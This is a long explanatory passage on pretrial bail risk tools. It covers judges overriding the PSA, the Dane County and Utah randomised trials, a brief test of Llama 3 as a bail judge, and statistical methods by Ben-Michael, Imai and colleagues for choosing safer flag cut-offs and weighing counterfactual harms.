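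On average, judges' overrides of the tool raised the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the tool at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to overrule.

The other 10 per cent of the judges beat the tool. They were much less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more lenient or experienced and had similar politics. In a survey, they said they paid attention to mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race. Consistent with these answers, court records showed that the weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and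 set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling. After hearing the case of someone arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges also became more likely to detain other people with low scores, which didn't improve their results.

These findings complicate McLaughlin and Spiess's advice, because their model is about judges who have useful information that the tool lacks. The fear of contradicting a tool keeps the best tenth of judges from using what they know, but it may also stop the others from overriding the tool and getting worse results. A court can't easily write a different rule for each judge, though it could tell judges how their own overrides turned out.

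### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial tested the effect of advice more directly, by randomizing whether the commissioner received the PSA printout. Each case had an equal chance of getting one, and the accused did not know whether there had been a printout. Any difference between the two groups must therefore come from the printout or from chance.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioner's decisions in the 1,891 first arrests with the release matrix's recommendations.

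| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Matrix recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Matrix recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Total cases** | **943** | **948** |

The printout raised the rate at which the commissioner's decisions agreed with the matrix from 70 to 76 per cent of cases. The commissioner set cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases without the printout and about 26 per cent with it, so the printout seems to have changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many did.

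Imai and colleagues, who analysed these cases first, found that the printout had little overall effect on the commissioner's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. They also found hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. It had little effect on differences by race.

The commissioner may have chosen more accurately who should get cash bail without changing how many people got it. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this by looking at two kinds of mistake. A signature bond is a mistake if the police rearrest the person. Cash bail is a mistake if the person would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. The records show the first kind of mistake, but nobody can observe the second.

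Randomisation gets around this because it lets us find the difference in mistakes between the two groups, even though we can't find the number in either. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that *N* people in each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance decided who went into which. Without the printout, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 540 of these people and sets unnecessary cash bail for the other *N* − 540. With the printout, 550 get signature bonds and *N* − 550 get unnecessary cash bail. The printout has therefore prevented ten unnecessary cash bail orders, whatever *N* is.

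In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout made no significant difference to either kind of mistake or to the total. It also didn't help the commissioner make better choices about when to overrule the matrix. They found it worthwhile to show the printout only when both six-level scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. Limiting it to those cases would avoid only about one mistake per 100 cases compared with never showing it. This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's suggestion that a tool should sometimes give no advice.

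These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The same researchers have since run a similar trial in Utah.

### The matrix without the commissioner

The trial had no group in which the matrix decided alone, but its data still provide some evidence about that policy. When the matrix and the commissioner agree, they make the same mistakes, so only the disagreements matter for comparing them. In the 195 cases where the matrix was harsher, the commissioner gave a signature bond, and the records show what happened. In the 89 cases where the matrix was milder, nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst the matrix could have done in those cases, which gives a range.

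Even in the range that most favoured it, the matrix set substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner, and there was no clear sign that it missed fewer rearrests. For non-white defendants, it made significantly more mistakes in total.

Whether the commissioner was better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' published analysis, the commissioner was clearly better at handling the risk of any rearrest only if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a rearrest after a signature bond. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. For violent rearrests, in the earlier version of the analysis, the commissioner was clearly better unless a rearrest is at least about three times as bad as an unnecessary order. Many people would consider a violent rearrest at least that bad, especially if the person could have paid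 the bail and gone home. The matrix was never clearly better, even when the researchers counted a missed rearrest as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary order.

### A language model instead of the matrix

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the matrix with Llama 3, an open language model Meta released in 2024. They told the model it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. They told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, but not how much each should count.

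Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioner. It set substantially more unnecessary cash bail for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants, with no clear sign that it missed fewer rearrests.

Today's models are much stronger, but no one seems to have published a test of them on these cases. Better reasoning could help only so much, because the model was given only a dozen facts about each person, while the commissioner also had a police officer's account and heard from two lawyers. A newer model might also be less harsh simply because its developers trained it differently. A more informative test would give the model the police account and tell it how bad each kind of mistake is.

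*Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on a different judicial task, using cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had. It also decided much as law students had in that experiment, so the researchers were unsure whether it was a better or worse judge. The result doesn't carry over to bail, where the law is usually simple and the hard part is predicting what someone will do.

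### Why the algorithm won in New York and not in Dane County

The studies compared different things.

| | New York City | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Decision trees trained on several hundred thousand local cases | Long-standing risk tool | PSA with the county's release matrix |
| Judges | The city's bail judges | The city's bail judges, who saw the advice | Mostly one commissioner |
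| Decision | Release or jail | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court dates | Missed court dates or rearrests | Rearrests |
| Comparison | Same share released | Same share released | Each at its own rate of cash bail |

The algorithm explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it. New York's algorithm used decision trees, which could find combinations of facts that a simple points system misses. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical formula also beat the judges, and that the gain from decision trees was only 25 per cent larger. New York's algorithm had an AUC of 0.71 for missed court dates, and the PSA's missed-court score did just as well in New Mexico.

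How the studies measured success probably matters more. Kleinberg and colleagues, and Angelova and colleagues, held the share of people released constant, so they compared only how well people were chosen for release. In Dane County, the matrix recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the commissioner set it in about 25 per cent. Following the matrix would mean more cash bail orders, and so almost automatically more unnecessary ones.

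A matrix can rank people by risk better than a commissioner and still make more mistakes, because it recommends cash bail for more people. Suppose 277 of 1,000 people would be rearrested on a signature bond. The commissioner sets cash bail for 250 people, 80 of whom would have been rearrested, which makes 170 unnecessary orders and 197 missed rearrests, or 367 mistakes. The matrix recommends cash bail for 360 people, 130 of whom would have been rearrested, which makes 230 unnecessary orders and 147 missed rearrests, or 377 mistakes. The matrix makes more mistakes even though 36 per cent of the people it flags would have been rearrested, compared with 32 per cent of those given cash bail by the commissioner. Nobody knows whether this happened in Dane County. A fairer test of the scores would use a matrix with a higher cut-off, which recommended cash bail only as often as the commissioner set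 it.

So the Dane County result is stronger evidence against the county's matrix than against the PSA's scores. The PSA's supporters no longer recommend that kind of matrix.

The outcomes also differ. Detention reliably prevents missed court dates. Cash bail may not prevent a new arrest, yet the Dane County analysis counts it as the right decision for anyone the police would have rearrested after release on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which applies to both the commissioner's decisions and the matrix's recommendations.

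New York's result is an average over many judges, while Dane County's depends mostly on one man, Hanson. If the city Angelova and colleagues studied is typical, about one judge in ten can improve on a risk tool. Hanson may be one of them, since he looked at the record behind the scores. A court with 20 magistrates could get a very different result from the same tool.

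## Putting a cost on triggering a flag

If a tool recommends cash bail too often, a county could raise the tool's cut-offs instead of abandoning it. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (final version 2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues quantified the trade-off between needless and missed warnings, then used the 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial to look for better rules than the PSA's.

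They count a violence flag as costing 1 unit and a violent rearrest as costing *u* units. So *u* is a cost ratio: at *u* = 10, one violent rearrest is as bad as ten flags. Let *y* be 1 if the police do not rearrest the person for violence and 0 if they do, and let *a* be 1 if the person has a flag and 0 if not. The value of a case is then

*u* × *y* − *a*.

Suppose a flag lowers the chance of a violent rearrest by *r*. The flag gains *u* × *r* and costs 1, so it is worthwhile only if

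*r* > 1 / *u*.

To be worth its cost, a flag has to cut the chance of violent rearrest by more than 14 percentage points at *u* = 7, 9 points at *u* = 11, and 5 points at *u* = 20.

These numbers are hard to meet, because a flag can't lower a risk by more than the risk itself. Dane County's rate of violent rearrest was 5.8 per cent, so even a flag that prevented every such rearrest would be worthwhile only if *u* was above 17. In the New Mexico study the rate among flagged people was 12.7 per cent, so a perfectly effective flag would need a *u* of about 8. When *u* is low, most flags can't be worthwhile however well they work, so the trial matters mainly for higher values.

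Printing a flag costs nothing once a clerk has looked up the record, so the 1 unit represents the consequences that may follow. If a flag makes jail more likely, the county pays to house, guard and transport more people, and those people and their families bear the other harms of detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues think policy makers should choose *u* with the affected communities, and they report which rule is best at each value from 1 to 20. In their main analysis, every flag has the same cost, whether or not it changes the judge's decision.

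### The cases nobody has seen

To evaluate a cut-off of six points, a researcher needs to know what would happen if the commissioner handled cases with four or five points without a flag on the printout. No such cases exist, because the PSA is a fixed rule that always flags those scores.

Standard methods for judging a new rule from old data need the old rule to have been partly random, so that some people got what the new rule would give them. The Dane County trial randomised which cases had a printout, but not which people were flagged. The cases without a printout still show how people with each number of points behave when the commissioner has no advice. Comparing them with cases that had one gives the effect of an unflagged printout on people with zero to three points, and of a flagged printout on people with four to six (nobody in the data had seven). The trial provides no data on the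 effect of an unflagged printout on people with more than three points, or of a flagged one on people with fewer than four.

A researcher could fit a curve to the known effects and extend it. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this on simulated data in their *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”*, with 500 to 2,000 people in each run, and got rules much worse than the one they started with. A curve can fit the observed point levels well and still be badly wrong at the next level.

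For the cut-off, they assumed only that effects change gradually, with a limit on how much an effect can differ between one point level and the next (a Lipschitz condition). Suppose that at three points an unflagged printout makes no difference to violent rearrest, give or take 1 percentage point, and that the effect can change by at most 3 percentage points per level. Then an unflagged printout could raise the rearrest rate, compared with no printout, by at most 4 percentage points at four points, 7 at five and 10 at six. The true effect could be anywhere within these limits, and more cases of the same kind would reduce only the 1-point uncertainty at three points.

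Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate each candidate rule using the measured effects wherever it agrees with the old rule. Wherever it differs, they assume the worst effects within the range. They then choose the rule with the best worst case. Because the old rule is one of the candidates, they replace it only if a new rule would be better even in its worst case.

### Searching for a cut-off

To illustrate the search with an invented example, suppose 310 people have a flag, 200 with four points, 100 with five and 10 with six. Suppose also that a flagged printout did not change the rate of violent rearrest at four or five points but cut it by 40 percentage points at six. The limits on an unflagged printout are the same as above.

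Raising the cut-off to five would remove 200 flags and, at worst, raise the violent rearrest rate among those people by 4 percentage points, which is 8 more rearrests. Raising it to six would remove another 100 flags and add up to 7 more rearrests. Abolishing the flag would remove the last 10 flags. The rearrest rate in that group could then rise by 50 points, 40 from losing the reduction the flag achieves and up to 10 more, which is 5 more rearrests. The worst-case gain from each change is the number of flags removed minus *u* times the extra rearrests.

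| New cut-off | Flags removed | Extra violent rearrests at worst | Gain at *u* = 1 | Gain at *u* = 10 | Gain at *u* = 20 | Gain at *u* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 200 | 8 | **192** | 120 | **40** | −40 |
| 6 points | 300 | 15 | 285 | **150** | 0 | −150 |
| No flags | 310 | 20 | **290** | 110 | −90 | −290 |

The best choice is to abolish the flag if *u* = 1, raise the cut-off from four to six if *u* = 10, and raise it to five if *u* = 20. If *u* = 30, every change could do more harm than good, so the county keeps the cut-off at four.

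### What the trial data support

For the real search, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to decide how much the printout's effect could change from one point level to the next. They estimated the effect at each level and took the largest difference between neighbouring levels, which was 1.6 percentage points for unflagged printouts and 43.3 for flagged ones. The true differences could be larger, so they multiplied both figures by a safety factor and repeated the search with factors from 1 to 10. They also allowed for sampling error by using ranges meant to cover the true values at all seven point levels at once with 80 per cent confidence.

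When *u* is 7 or less, the cut-off rises to at least six points, even with a safety factor of 10. With a factor of 3, the cut-off returns to its old value of four once *u* reaches 13. The old rule flagged about 16 per cent of the 1,891 people, or roughly 300. A cut-off of six would flag 95 per cent fewer, or about 15.

The switch comes at a cost ratio of 13, where a flag has to prevent about 8 violent rearrests per 100 people flagged to be worthwhile. So with a safety factor of 3, the data can't rule out that removing the flag from people with four or five points would raise their rate of violent rearrest by about 8 percentage points. Somebody who considers a violent rearrest 20 times as bad as a flag has reason not to risk an increase that large.

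The data do not show that such harm is likely. Based on the case table in Imai and colleagues, the police rearrested for violence 60 of the 948 people with a printout (6.3 per cent) and 49 of the 943 without one (5.2 per cent). Rearrests were more common with the tool, which is meant to prevent violence, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The supplemental appendix breaks the effects down by points. At four points, where the flag first appears, the printout hardly changed the commissioner's bail decisions or the rate of violent rearrest. The best evidence against the current cut-off is at five points, where the printout raised the share of people given cash bail by more than 30 percentage points with no meaningful change in violent rearrest. But the trial tested the whole printout, and for anyone with a flag, the release matrix also recommended cash bail with the strictest supervision.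 The trial can't separate the effect of the flag from the effect of that advice.

Among people with six points, violent rearrests fell by roughly 40 percentage points, but that figure is not very reliable. Only about 15 people had six points, so each side of the comparison had seven or eight, and a gap of 40 percentage points is about three people. A fall that large would also mean that at least 40 per cent of the group would have been rearrested for violence without the printout. In Portland and New Mexico, the rate among flagged people was 10 to 13 per cent.

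Those 15 or so people also explain why the search never leads to a stricter rule. The jump of 43 percentage points between scores of five and six sets the limit on how fast the effect of a flag can change. With a safety factor of 3, that limit becomes 130 percentage points, which is too high to rule anything out. In the worst case, then, flagging somebody with a score of three could do great harm. The search could raise the cut-off or leave it alone, but it had no real chance of lowering it, so the result doesn't help a county that worries about violent people the flag misses.

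Daniel has four points, so a cut-off of six would remove his flag. The matrix would still recommend cash bail, because his score of 5 for new criminal activity is enough on its own. But it would suggest a lower amount, and he would avoid the maximum supervision that comes with a flag.

### Changing the points

A county could also keep the cut-off and change how many points each risk factor adds. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the cut-off at four points and the flag's existing risk factors, then searched whole-number weights for the combination with the best worst-case result.

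With several factors, the assumption about gradual change no longer fits, so they assumed instead that each factor adds a fixed amount to the effect of the printout, whatever the other factors are. This makes the effect easier to estimate in the missing cases, because for each factor, such as a violent charge, the data include both people with a flag and people without one.

When a violent rearrest is as bad as a flag, the rule with the best worst-case outcome flags nobody. At intermediate cost ratios, it gives fewer points than the PSA for earlier violent convictions and for a violent current charge. At ratios of *u* = 14 or more, it is the same as the PSA's rule. Taking one point off the battery charge would remove Daniel's flag.

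The search can take points for violence out of a violence flag because it is for people whom a flagged printout makes less likely to be violent, not for the facts that best predict violence. A violent charge may predict violence well and still be a poor reason for a flag, since the commissioner can already read the charge.

The return to the PSA's rule at a cost ratio of 14 applies to the 80 per cent confidence level. A county that accepted a lower level would move further from that rule at the same cost ratio, with a higher chance that the new rule was worse.

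The new weights depend on the assumption that factors simply add up, which is doubtful. A violent charge and three violent convictions together give at least four points, so everyone with both has been flagged. If pairs of factors can have effects of their own, the data cannot show how an unflagged printout would affect such people. When Ben-Michael and colleagues allowed for pairs, they could not safely change the rule at any reasonable confidence level once *u* was above 1. They then tested for pair effects and found no sign of them among unflagged people, but among flagged people they found a pattern that chance alone would produce about 7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against the assumption, and they warn readers not to make too much of the results.

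They also tried a cost that rises with the number of flags, because jailing many people from one community does more harm than the sum of the individual cases. In the simplest version, each flag costs 1 plus the share of people flagged, so if 16 per cent are flagged, each flag costs 1.16. The rising cost led to fewer flags at every cost ratio. Using every factor in the PSA, including missed court dates, had the opposite effect, because there was more to estimate from the same cases and the method returned to the old rule sooner.

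### The other scores and the release matrix

The data were of little use to the method except for the violence flag. To learn about the two six-level scores, a researcher would need data on people with the same fact in their record at every level. But somebody who has served a sentence, for example, gets at least two points for new criminal activity and so can never score 1. For both scores, if the predicted event counts as more than twice as bad as a one-level rise in the score, the method keeps the old rule if it makes any allowance for sampling error. Reducing the six levels to low and high didn't help.

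The release matrix was barely more informative. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at the 1,544 cases in which the two scores decided the recommendation, leaving out those with a flag or another automatic trigger. They put a cost of 1 on recommending cash bail and again varied the cost of a violent rearrest. The matrix never recommends a signature bond for anyone with a 5 or 6 on either score, and never recommends cash bail for anyone with a very low score. The two recommendations can therefore be compared only at the middle scores, where the numbers are very small. For example, only three people with a 3 for new criminal activity had a cash bail recommendation.

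With a high cost on violence and no allowance for sampling error, the best rule recommended cash bail for everyone in that middle region, which is harsher than the county's matrix. Even a slight allowance for error removed this result. The old boundary moved only when both the cost ratio and the required confidence were low. So although the matrix had been found to set more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner, this did not lead to a better matrix, because it is easier to measure a rule's mistakes than to show that a particular replacement would make fewer.

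### Moving the cost to the judge's order

The weakest part of the main analysis is the price on the flag itself. A flag that the commissioner ignores jails nobody, but it still costs 1 unit. At four points, where the printout hardly changed bail decisions, most of the saving from a higher cut-off is therefore a saving on paper. (Some flags could do harm in another way, since the prosecutor sees the printout too.)

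The supplemental appendix moves the cost to the commissioner's decision. The value of a case becomes

*u* × *y* − *d*,

where *d* is 1 if the commissioner sets cash bail and 0 if not. A flag is now costly only if it leads to a cash bail order that the commissioner would not otherwise have made.

This is a more sensible way to set the cost, but it adds a second unknown. Nobody has seen how people with four or five points behave when their printout has no flag, or what the commissioner would decide about them. In the worst case, removing the flag leads to more violence and the commissioner sets just as much cash bail as before. Ben-Michael and colleagues relearned the weights using this cost. When they ignored sampling error, the rule changed drastically in response to noise. With any allowance for error, they found no safe change.

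They attribute this to the printout's small effects on both the commissioner and the defendants. The case for a more lenient flag therefore depends on treating each flag as a harm in itself. They report this test only for the weights, not for the simple choice of a cut-off, where the jump in cash bail at five points might have given a clearer answer.

Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, so relating the cost of a flag to the cost of detention takes further assumptions. Suppose a flag raises the chance of cash bail by 30 percentage points, as the printout did at five points, and half of the people given cash bail stay in jail for a month. Then 100 flags lead to 15 extra months in jail. If jail is the only harm, a month in jail has the same cost as about 6.7 flags.

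| A violent rearrest is as bad as | Cost ratio *u* for the flag |
|---|---|
| 5 days in jail | about 1 |
| 1 month in jail | about 7 |
| 2 months in jail | about 13 |
| 6 months in jail | 40 |

The rows for five days and six months mark the range that Ben-Michael and colleagues take from Stevenson and Mayson's survey. Half of the respondents' answers about serious assault fall within it. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the range directly with *u*, as ratios from one-sixth to 6, and conclude that any value in it would justify changing the flag. They add that a benchmark larger than the one based on detention may suit a flag better. By the rough conversion here, it should be much larger. The median respondent, who thought an assault as bad as a month in jail, would still favour a cut-off of six. Somebody who thought it as bad as six months would have a *u* far above 13, where the choice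 switches to the old rule. At four points the printout led to almost no extra cash bail, so the equivalent *u* would be higher still.

The ratios in the table rise if fewer people with cash bail orders stay in jail or if they stay for less than a month, and fall if they stay longer. The cost of a flag also depends on the commissioner. Hanson gave the flag little weight, and a judge who set cash bail for every flagged person would make each flag more costly and perhaps more useful.

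### What "safe" covers

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a new rule safe if it is unlikely to be worse than the old one, as judged by the chosen *u*. A rule that is safe at *u* = 5 may seem dangerous to someone who would have chosen 50, and Ben-Michael and colleagues say the safety property is uninformative for such people. The property also covers only violent rearrest. A higher cut-off might lead to more missed court dates or thefts, which the search for a new flag leaves out.

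The assumptions about effects also have to be right. The 80 per cent confidence level allows a higher chance of error than the 95 per cent researchers usually require. Changing the level moves the point at which the old cut-off returns but not the general pattern. A stricter level makes a harmful change less likely but makes the county more likely to keep a bad rule.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the new rule's value won't fall below the old rule's by more than an allowance for sampling error, but this guarantee is loose. With 1,891 cases and *u* = 10, the allowance is more than 4 units per person at 70 per cent certainty, while removing every flag in the county would save only about 0.16 units per person. Guarantees of this kind are usually very pessimistic, and in the simulations the chosen rules did better than the old one on average. But in a trial of this size, the theorem adds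 little, and the protection depends on the cautious ranges and on how realistic the assumptions are.

Caution also favours keeping whichever rule came first. If the PSA's developers had set the cut-off at six, the Dane County data would show how people with four and five points behave without a flag, but the effect of flagging them would be unknown. At *u* = 20, a county that starts with a cut-off of four keeps it, and one that started with six would probably keep that too, because flagging more people would be the risky change. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for changing a rule is not evidence that the rule is good.

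Other ways of choosing a rule favor the existing one less. A county could minimize its regret, the largest possible gap between the results of the rule it picks and those of the best available rule. Or it could weigh the possibilities by how likely they are, instead of planning for the worst. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai's *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) takes the second approach and applies it to military security assessments in the Vietnam War. It chooses the rule with the highest expected value, subject to a cap on the probability that a randomly chosen group would do worse than under the existing policy. Without the cap, maximizing expected value can lead to a recommendation to treat everyone in a group about which almost nothing is known.

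A Bayesian version for the violence flag might give less weight to the strange result at six points than a worst-case search does, but somebody would have to state in advance how likely the different effects are. A trial that randomised the flag itself for people with four or five points would be more informative. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that ethical and practical obstacles can make randomising an algorithm's output impossible. But the Dane County trial withheld the whole printout from half the defendants, and withholding only the flag would be a smaller step.

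## Counting what would have happened under the other decision

The Dane County search assigned a cost to a flag. But a judge chooses between releasing someone and setting cash bail, and a risk score predicts only what would happen if that person were released.

Suppose two defendants, Daniel and Marcus, have the same record, the same score and the same 40 per cent chance of rearrest if they go home on a promise to return. Marcus's trouble comes from a feud with a neighbour. If the judge sets cash bail, his parents will pay it on condition that he lives with them across the city until the trial, and his chance of rearrest will drop to 10 per cent. Daniel can't pay, so he would spend three weeks in jail, lose his job and come out with the same 40 per cent chance. Cash bail would prevent 30 rearrests among 100 people like Marcus and none among 100 people like Daniel, so the judge should release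 Daniel even though his printout is identical to Marcus's.

### Four types of defendant

In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues sort defendants by what would happen under both decisions.

| Type | Rearrest if released? | Rearrest if the judge sets cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

People with high risk scores include both those whose rearrest cash bail would prevent and those who would be rearrested either way. People with low scores include both those who would not be rearrested either way and those whom cash bail would push into crime. Cash bail could plausibly have this last effect, since detention in Philadelphia and Miami raised rearrests after the case ended.

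Nobody can see both outcomes for one person, and even someone who knew both rearrest rates exactly couldn't work out the mix of types. For 100 people like Marcus, 40 rearrests after release and 10 after cash bail fit either of these mixes, and anything in between:

| Type | If cash bail never backfires | If it backfires as often as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 50 |
| Backlash | 0 | 10 |
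| Preventable | 30 | 40 |
| Hopeless | 10 | 0 |

A triage score would estimate a defendant's chance of being each type, and a table rating the harm of each decision for each type would turn those chances into a decision. Imai and colleagues set out the framework and try it on real cases, but they don't build a score for courts to use.

### Regret, and one set of numbers

The types let a county penalize a decision that turned out to be needless. If the judge sets cash bail for a safe defendant and for a preventable one, the police rearrest neither, and an ordinary table of penalties treats the two cases alike. Imai and colleagues add a numerical penalty, which they call regret, when the defendant would not have been rearrested if released.

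They set the cost of a rearrest after release at 1 and measure everything else against it. Let *c* be the cost of a cash bail order, *k* the cost of a rearrest after cash bail, and *r* the regret for cash bail when release would have gone well. They also charge a smaller regret, *r* × *k*, for releasing someone who would have stayed out of trouble on cash bail. With Y(0) and Y(1) equal to 1 for a rearrest and 0 for none, as before,

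utility of release = −Y(0) − *r* × *k* × (1 − Y(1))

utility of cash bail = −*c* − *k* × Y(1) − *r* × (1 − Y(0)).

Take *c* = 0.2, *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, values chosen here only to make the sums easy:

| Type | Release | Cash bail | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.2 | −0.6 | Release |
| Backlash | 0 | −1.1 | Release |
| Preventable | −1.2 | −0.2 | Cash bail |
| Hopeless | −1.0 | −0.7 | Cash bail |

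Two entries look odd. Releasing a safe person has a loss of 0.2 even though nothing went wrong, because the formula adds regret whenever cash bail would have gone well, whatever happened after release. Cash bail also has a lower loss than release for the hopeless, even though it doesn't stop them, because *k* makes a rearrest after cash bail count half as much as one after release. Imai and colleagues justify a *k* below 1 by saying that a crime can look worse when the judge had let the person go. Newspapers may treat judges that way, but a robbery does the victim the same harm whether or not the robber had posted bail. A county that cares only about harm should set *k* at 1.

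### Why the utility has to be additive

With these numbers, the total for 100 people like Marcus is −58 if the judge releases them all and −49 if the judge sets cash bail for them all. Both mixes in the earlier table give these totals. For cash bail, the first mix gives 60 × −0.6 for the safe, 30 × −0.2 for the preventable and 10 × −0.7 for the hopeless, which add up to −49. The second gives 50 × −0.6 for the safe, 40 × −0.2 for the preventable and 10 × −1.1 for the backlash cases, which also add up to −49. So cash bail is better for people like Marcus, and the judge doesn't need to know the mix to see this. For 100 people like Daniel, the totals are −52 for release and −64 for cash bail, so the judge should release them.

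This works because each utility is additive, meaning it is a sum in which Y(0) and Y(1) appear in separate terms. Its average therefore depends only on the two rearrest rates.

Now suppose the county adds a penalty of 1 whenever cash bail causes a rearrest. If cash bail causes none, its total stays at −49. If it causes a rearrest for ten of the 100, its total falls to −59, and release is better by one point. The right decision now depends on how many rearrests cash bail causes, which cannot be determined from any data.

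Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. They assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to how they would have behaved, and that some of them received each decision. Researchers can then calculate the difference in expected utility between any two decision rules if the utility is additive, but generally not otherwise. If cash bail never causes a rearrest, only the first mix is possible, and the difference can be calculated for any utility. But the Utah data below count rearrests over two years, which is long enough that losing a job because of cash bail could lead to a rearrest.

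### Counting harm done more heavily than harm not prevented

An additive utility cannot represent the view, which many people hold, that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On one reading, the medical rule to do no harm means that killing a patient with a drug is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. The equivalent for bail is that a rearrest the court caused is worse than one it failed to prevent. The extra penalty of 1 represents this view.

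Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work out how to choose a rule when someone insists on counting what would have happened under the other decision. They calculate the smallest and largest number of people the intervention could be harming, given the two rates, and pick the rule that does best in the worst case. For 100 people like Marcus, that number is between 0 and 10, so cash bail could be anywhere from 9 points better than release to 1 point worse.

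The worst case depends on the comparison. A county that wants to be sure of doing no worse than if it released everybody will release Marcus, because cash bail might be 1 point worse. If it instead wants to be sure of doing no worse than if it set cash bail for everybody, it will set cash bail for him. A county could also try to keep its largest possible mistake as small as possible. Cash bail could be up to 1 point worse than release, while release could be up to 9 points worse than cash bail, so this county would also set cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied such rules to an invasive heart test and found that who should get it varied substantially with the comparison and the weight given to harm.

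Some statisticians think such preferences are incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil gave the example of Russian roulette with a choice between a gun that kills one time in six and one that kills one time in seven. Everyone should prefer the second, but a utility that gives only half credit for a life saved by choosing it can rank the first higher.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same odds to a bail hearing. About 83 per cent of people would avoid rearrest after release and 86 per cent after cash bail. If a person's two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of people and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge who counts a prevented rearrest as half as important as a caused one would release the person, and that choice no longer looks absurd. They also prove that such preferences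 obey the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they cover what would have happened as well as what did happen. To someone who looks only at what did happen, the same preferences can seem circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but the bail example makes backlash look more common than the rates require. The same rates of 83 and 86 per cent could also arise if cash bail prevented rearrest for 2 per cent of people and caused none. The independence assumption is also unlikely to hold, since a person who would be rearrested after one decision is surely more likely than average to be rearrested after the other.

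### The Utah trial

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. They randomly assigned each defendant to a group whose judges would or would not see the PSA printout, and the defendant stayed in that group for any later arrest. There was no hearing, so defendants couldn't know whether the judge had a printout. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests.

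Judges could choose release without money, low cash bail, high cash bail or remand. For the main analysis, Imai and colleagues grouped these decisions into release or cash bail, and the release matrix's advice into release or something harsher. The table shows each combination of advice and decision as a share of all cases in its group, and the share of people in that combination whom the police rearrested or cited for a new offence within two years.

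| Advice and decision | Share without printout | Rearrest rate | Share with printout | Rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to release, judge released | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Advice to release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Harsher advice, judge released | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| Harsher advice, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |

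These judges were far harsher than the matrix, which recommended release in about two-thirds of cases. In those cases, judges set cash bail four-fifths of the time without the printout and almost three-quarters of the time with it. Release without money rose from 18.3 per cent of all Utah cases without the printout to 23.6 per cent with it, a difference much too large to be chance. In Dane County, the printout hardly changed the number of cash bail orders.

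As in Dane County, the rearrest rates can't show whether cash bail worked, because the judges chose who got it and some of those people spent time in jail.

Comparing the whole group with the printout to the whole group without it avoids this problem. Adding up the rows gives a rearrest rate of about 17 per cent with the printout and 16 per cent without it. For every 100 cases, the printout led to 5.3 fewer cash bail orders and about 0.8 more rearrests. If that is right, and a rearrest is equally bad after either decision, the printout did more good than harm as long as a cash bail order is at least a sixth as bad as a rearrest. But the 0.8 is uncertain. With groups of this size, the true change could be anything from a small fall to a rise of more than two rearrests per 100 cases.

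### How the costs change the answer

Imai and colleagues repeated the comparison for a wide range of costs, with *c* and *k* anywhere from 0 to 1 and *r* at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. For each combination, they tested whether the data clearly favoured judges with the printout, judges without it, or neither. More combinations favoured the printout as the cost assigned to cash bail rose, as one would expect when the printout makes judges milder.

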